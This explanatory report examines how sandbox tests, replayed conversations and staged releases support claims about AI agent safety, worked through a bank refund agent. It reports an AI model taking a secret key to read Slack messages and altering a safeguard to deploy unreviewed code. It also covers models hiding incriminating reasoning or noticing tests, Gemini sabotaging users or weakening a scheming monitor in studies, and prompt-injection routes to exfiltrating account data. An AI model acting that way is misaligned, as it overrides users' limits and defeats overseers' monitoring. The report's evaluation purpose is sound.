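OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer use of the method, in which GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each replayed the last part of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a safeguard so that it could deploy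 unreviewed code. Testers who write scenarios by hand might not have thought of either case.

The drop from 73 to 34 is too large to be chance, but it may overstate the improvement. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and less than 1% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this check doesn't account for suspicions the models left unstated.

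The judging model picked Astra's simulated runs as real 42.6% of the time, so these replays were somewhat easier to recognise as simulated than the earlier ones. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* mentions that tool errors and unexpected file changes make models suspect a test, in real use as well as in simulation. If so, a bank that injects faults into replayed conversations may make its agent more suspicious, but no more than the same faults would in production.

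### A version that outsiders can run

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which would misbehave more, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

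WildChat's conversations are old, but they predict real-world misalignment better than one might expect. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that they even provoked calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate. But for six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others, though a few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure. About two thirds of the conversations used had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

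Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grading model raised the average error for the deceptive behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance. In the companion study, which included more models, the error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. That makes sense, because a grader that sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that the model is hiding doubts.

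Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies by how often a judging model found something wrong. They compared the ranking of 11 of these models with results from Petri, which uses invented scenarios to test for severe misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs severe misbehaviour, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, so a bank that cares about rare and serious failures should not rely on the first.

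### What the replays leave out

OpenAI's main study excludes business accounts, companies that use the models through their own software, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who haven't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. A bank that builds an agent on an OpenAI model is therefore excluded. The published rates describe ChatGPT's users, and the bank can't assume they apply to its customers.

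The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. In the bank's much smaller sample of 20,000 conversations, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 would have about a 14% chance of never appearing. Attack tests are needed for these cases because they produce the rare situation on purpose.

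Old conversations also contain only what people asked the old model to do. If the bank lets its new agent open accounts as well as issue refunds, none of the replayed emails will ask for a new account. The mix of requests changes even without a new product. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between models, though changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. They now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

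Finally, the method replays only one reply, so the results would include a customer who wears the agent down over six messages only if the old conversation contained the first five. Early experiments with longer simulations did not improve the forecasts, but those experiments used chats.

### Choosing between labels and replays

| | ProxyDrift | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the protected environment | 21 labels for each session, and the daily totals | The rate of each misbehaviour |
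| What the system under test reads | Invented requests | Real conversations without identifying details |
| What it can find | A test set that no longer matches real use; poor results on common kinds of request | New kinds of misbehaviour, and how common each kind will be |
| What it is likely to miss | Anything the labels do not describe; rare combinations | Rare failures, new uses and problems that develop over several replies |
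| Who can run it | The operator of a service, even if its developers may not read the traffic | A company that may process its users' conversations; outsiders with public data |

The replays release less information than ProxyDrift but expose more inside the protected environment. The new model and the graders process whole conversations, and removing names leaves the same risk as masking does. The simulation also gives an untested agent real customer data. If that agent could reach the internet, a hostile instruction in an old email might get it to send the data out. The bank would need to keep this sandbox as secure as its live systems and run attack tests elsewhere, on invented data, whenever possible.

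ProxyDrift's requests are safer to share, but its labels describe only the user's request. Levit and colleagues leave the accompanying documents for later work, so the bank would still have to create a matching account for each email. Comparing the totals, like other comparisons of inputs, also doesn't detect a change in the right answer.

A bank with enough traffic could use both. It could use its daily totals to choose the mix of synthetic emails for the main sandbox, where testers can freely attack the agent and break its tools. Before each new version goes live, a small group authorized to handle customer data could replay recent conversations inside the protected environment and release only the rates. The bank would have no such conversations for its first agent, but it could replay emails that its clerks have answered, though customers may write differently once they know a machine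 is reading.

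## What a sandbox result supports about live use

Suppose the bank's agent has passed all of its tests, and the bank wants to claim that the agent will not send account data to outsiders. The tests show only that the agent sent none in those runs, with those emails and those tools. The bank needs further evidence for the broader claim.

### The weakest necessary evidence

Singh and colleagues sort the evidence for a claim into fifteen kinds, such as the completeness of the logs and the quality of the attacks. They grade each kind as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and treat anything unclear as absent. For a claim D, Rel(D) is the set of kinds whose failure would be enough to invalidate the argument. If e(d) is the grade of one kind, the highest grade the claim can have is

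L(D) = min e(d), for all d in Rel(D)

Here are some invented grades for the bank's claim:

| Evidence the claim needs | What the bank has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A record of everything the agent sends out | Complete logs of its emails and web requests | Strong |
| Limits that hold on real accounts | Nothing, because the tests used a mock mail server | Absent |
| Attacks like a real fraudster's | 500 fixed hostile emails and no adaptive search | Weak |
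| A match between sandbox and live behaviour | A comparison on 50 old emails | Weak |

The claim's grade is "absent", and running another 10,000 ordinary emails through the sandbox would not change it. The grade would rise to "weak" if the bank thoroughly tested the real mail server's limits on who can receive what. To raise it further, the bank would have to improve both the attacks and the comparison with live behaviour.

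Singh and colleagues similarly grade support for the claim of safe use on real accounts as absent for WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments for agents. Complete, repeatable records of successful tasks there are not evidence that permission limits would hold on real accounts. The records can still support the claim that the agent completes tasks with the sandbox's own tools.

The bank can also make its claim depend less on the model by adding a filter that blocks any email containing account details unless it is going to the customer's registered address. The claim then rests mainly on the filter, which needs its own tests. The model's resistance to attack still matters unless the filter works independently of the model. For example, if the agent can change a customer's registered address, a fraudster could have it do that first. A fraudster could also have the agent spell out an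 account number in words, which a filter that looks for digits would miss.

The rule is cautious and rather coarse. It gives no extra credit for two independent safeguards that are each moderately reliable, even though both would have to fail before any data got out. The grades also depend on the grader's judgement. The paper's worked examples contain no new experiments, so they cannot show whether higher grades go with fewer failures in live use. Singh and colleagues say that the result is not a probability of safety, and that strong grades throughout do not prove a claim. The rule is most useful for showing the bank what to measure next.

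### What 3,000 clean runs can rule out

If the agent leaks data in a share p of conversations, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but a rate of 0.1% would produce 3,000 clean runs about one time in twenty.

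| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Leaks a month at that rate, in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A bank that handles a million conversations a month therefore cannot use 3,000 clean runs to rule out a thousand leaks a month. One leak in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%. If the bank then fixes the fault and reruns the same emails, a clean result mostly shows that the fix worked, so the bank needs new emails to estimate the rate again.

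The runs may also be less informative than 3,000 independent runs would be. If they consist of 300 emails, each tried ten times, and the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the email, the repeats add little and the bound is closer to 1% than to 0.1%. Even if the runs are independent, using a checking program that catches only 80% of leaks raises the bound to 3 / (0.8 × 3,000), or 0.125%.

### When the inputs change, or an attacker chooses them

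The bound applies only to the mix of inputs that the bank sampled. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test emails contained a forwarded letter. With no leaks in those 30 runs, the upper bound on the leak rate for such emails is about 9.5%. The bank then warns customers about a fraud, and they forward so many suspicious letters that such emails grow to 5% of the million received each month. The agent could leak data in up to 4,750 of those 50,000 conversations without contradicting the test, although the overall bound seemed to allow only a thousand leaks.

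Attackers are a more serious problem because they do not pick their emails at random. Suppose the agent leaks data in response to one wording in a million. A random sample of 3,000 emails has only a 0.3% chance of including that wording, but a fraudster who finds it can use it in every email, which raises the leak rate for those emails to 100%. This is why adaptive attacks can succeed on most of the tasks where fixed texts almost always failed.

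More random samples would hardly help against this fraudster, so the bank needs attack tests. If no attack succeeds, the result supports a claim about attackers with a budget and knowledge similar to the testers', but not about a failure rate per million conversations. The bank should also limit what one successful attack can obtain. If the agent can open only the account of the customer it is serving, an attack exposes that account rather than potentially every account in the database.

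### Do realistic tests find more harm or less?

All these figures assume that the agent behaves in the sandbox as it would in production. If it doesn't, the bank would want to know whether the figures are too high or too low, and researchers have reported results in both directions.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and concluded that the more realistic ones systematically report more unsafe behaviour. Its main example is *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), in which agents use real tools inside containers and behave unsafely 50% to 86% of the time, compared with a 23.9% failure rate in ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools.

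These two figures are a poor comparison because the 23.9% belongs to the safest agent that ToolEmu tested, while the other figure is a range across models. The tasks and models also differ. *OpenAgentSafety* counts only tasks in which the agent reached a point where it could do harm. If an agent reaches such a point in 40 of 100 tasks and acts unsafely in 24, its rate is 60% by that method and 24% if all tasks count. Human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified, and correcting for this would widen the gap. These numbers don't show how much of the difference comes from realism.

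Li and colleagues also ran the same twelve models on several benchmarks, which should be more informative. Ten of the models never obeyed an injected instruction in InjecAgent, a simpler test, but every model did so in at least 40% of cases in AgentDojo, which they class as more realistic. Some of the individual results look doubtful, which weakens the apparent support for their conclusion. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reportedly obeyed every injected instruction in AgentDojo. This is hard to reconcile with the public competition, in which attackers hijacked the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5 in only 0.5% of attempts.

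Li and colleagues attribute the result to very capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones, but a scoring error seems more likely. They calculated the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. If that score already counts successful attacks, their calculation inverted the results, and the three models resisted every attack.

Google researchers Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Gram*, which tested Gemini models for sabotage in 17 simulated coding and research scenarios that gave them a reason to undermine their users or safeguards. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. Making the environments more realistic and removing prompts that nudged the models towards misbehaviour tended to bring the rate close to zero.

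*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* helps explain why. Gemini often recognised a scenario as fiction and played the part of a misaligned AI. It also pursued its goals too eagerly and ignored limits that nobody had stated. When the researchers told the model running the simulation to provoke misbehaviour instead of only observing, the rate rose to as much as 8%.

In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. Deleting a single sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. That sentence was a nudge, and a scenario can be realistic with or without one, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of realism. The reported fall to near zero combines the effects of removing nudges and making scenarios more realistic. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers argues that a model this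 sensitive to trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, because people won't manage to avoid every such phrase in real use.

A companion study, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026), tested realism more directly by giving Gemini coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code. Some of that code monitors models like Gemini for scheming, so a model trying to escape oversight had an opportunity to weaken the monitor. The researchers saw no scheming unless they added prompts that gave Gemini a hidden goal or encouraged it to act independently. With those prompts it sometimes schemed, so the test could at least detect the behaviour.

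The benchmarks and the Google studies measure different kinds of harm. Sabotage in a contrived story can be a response to the story, and in that case it disappears when the story is removed. An agent can delete the wrong file or send data to the wrong person without any dramatic motive, and it has more chances to do so when it has working tools and long tasks.

Ahlqvist and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by varying the realism of the same scenarios. With greater realism, their measure of concerning behaviour rose for three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which more often went along with harm buried in routine work. The measure fell for GPT-5.5, partly because the model no longer took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in the realistic versions.

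Less realistic tests can also find more faults. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing for longer tests with several branches, the worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than the realistic tests did, but looked much less like real use. The bank could use many crude tests to find faults and fewer realistic ones to estimate how often those faults occur.

A leak of account data is more likely to start with a plausible request than with a dramatic story, so the bank should expect realistic tests to find more leaks than crude ones. It should not be reassured by the near-zero rate of sabotage.

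### From the sandbox to full release

The most realistic test is live use, which can cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about fully realistic tests without precautions, but argues that current tests could become much more realistic before becoming significantly more dangerous. Companies usually move to live use in steps, so that each step exposes only as many people as the evidence so far justifies.

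| Step | What it reveals that a sandbox cannot | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | How the agent handles today's requests and real accounts | Customers whose data the agent reads |
| Small release | How customers respond, and what the real payment system does | The selected customers, and anyone whose data or money the agent mishandles |
| Full release with automatic rollback | Rare failures, effects of heavy use and determined attackers | Every customer, until the rollback |
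| Trial supervised by a regulator | How the regulator applies the law to the system | The trial's participants, under agreed safeguards |

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the agent receives a copy of each live email while a clerk answers the customer. The agent can look up the real account but can't change it, and its refund requests go to a mock system. Staff then compare its decisions with the clerk's. Unlike deployment simulation, which replays old conversations, silent running uses current emails and account data. It can't show how customers would react to the agent, because they are replying to the clerk.

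A million conversations a month would supply 3,000 runs in a little over two hours. Checking them is the bottleneck, since the n in 3/n counts only the runs that a person or an automated tool has checked for leaks. Silent running can also do harm, because a hostile instruction in a live email could make the agent send real account data to a website. The bank must therefore block the agent's outgoing connections, as it did in the sandbox.

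In a small release, sometimes called a canary release, the agent serves perhaps 1% of customers, or 10,000 conversations a month. At a leak rate of 0.1%, the bank would expect ten leaks instead of a thousand. It should choose the customers at random, because volunteers may be more patient or more comfortable with technology than other customers. It should also have the agent handle all of a chosen customer's conversations, so that none switches between the agent and a clerk.

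A small live trial can miss some failures. A leak that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000. The payment system may easily handle 1% of the traffic but slow down under all of it, which could trigger repeated retries. Fraudsters may have little reason to study an agent that few customers use.

Automatic rollback returns customers to the old version, or to clerks, when a monitored figure crosses a limit. The bank should monitor the agent's procedure as well as its results, because an agent that skips identity checks may do so many times before anyone loses money. Qi and colleagues recommend tracking signals such as broken constraints alongside outcomes.

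A lower rollback limit catches more bad versions but also withdraws more good ones. Suppose the old version averages ten complaints per 10,000 conversations, and the bank rolls back the new one if it reaches twenty. If the new version is no worse, chance alone will trigger a rollback about 0.3% of the time. But if it has doubled the complaint rate, the bank will miss this in its first 10,000 conversations about 47% of the time.

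Rollback also limits only future harm. Suppose the bank takes two days to notice a leak rate of 0.1%. By then, the agent will have leaked data in about 67 conversations at full release, or fewer than one on average at 1% of traffic. Going back to the old version cannot recall those emails or delete false notes the agent saved. The old version may also be unavailable if the company hosting the model has withdrawn it. For leaks, a filter that blocks an email before it goes out is more useful than a fast rollback.

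### Trials supervised by a regulator

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox for supervised trials of AI systems, which it can set up jointly with other states. A company that takes part agrees a plan with the supervising authority, and the trial can include supervised testing in real conditions. The authority can stop the trial if the company cannot adequately reduce a significant risk. Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use to help show that it complies with the Act. The company remains liable for harm to other people, but the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

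Article 59 allows a company in a sandbox to reuse personal data collected for other purposes only if the system serves certain public interests, such as health or transport safety, and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. A refund agent is unlikely to qualify.

Articles 60 and 61 cover real-world tests outside a sandbox, for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses. That list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, but a refund agent probably falls outside it. The main conditions are still a useful model for the bank:

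- The authority must approve the testing plan, and the company must register the test.
- The test can last up to six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- Participants must normally give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

The last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the bank can reverse a refused refund but can't take back an email that gave Maria Lopez's account details to a stranger.

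The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave member states until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing parts of the Act's timetable, so a company planning a trial should check the current text for the dates that apply to it.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority offers both a Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing, which is for firms that are ready to try a system in the market. Firms could use such a trial to settle questions that they can't answer with any technical test, such as whether an email about a duplicate fee counts as a formal complaint with its own deadlines.

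However, supervision does not strengthen weak measurements. Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation in a regulatory sandbox for technical validation or certification. They also point out that an exit report that leaves out the scenarios that failed can mislead even when every record in it is genuine.
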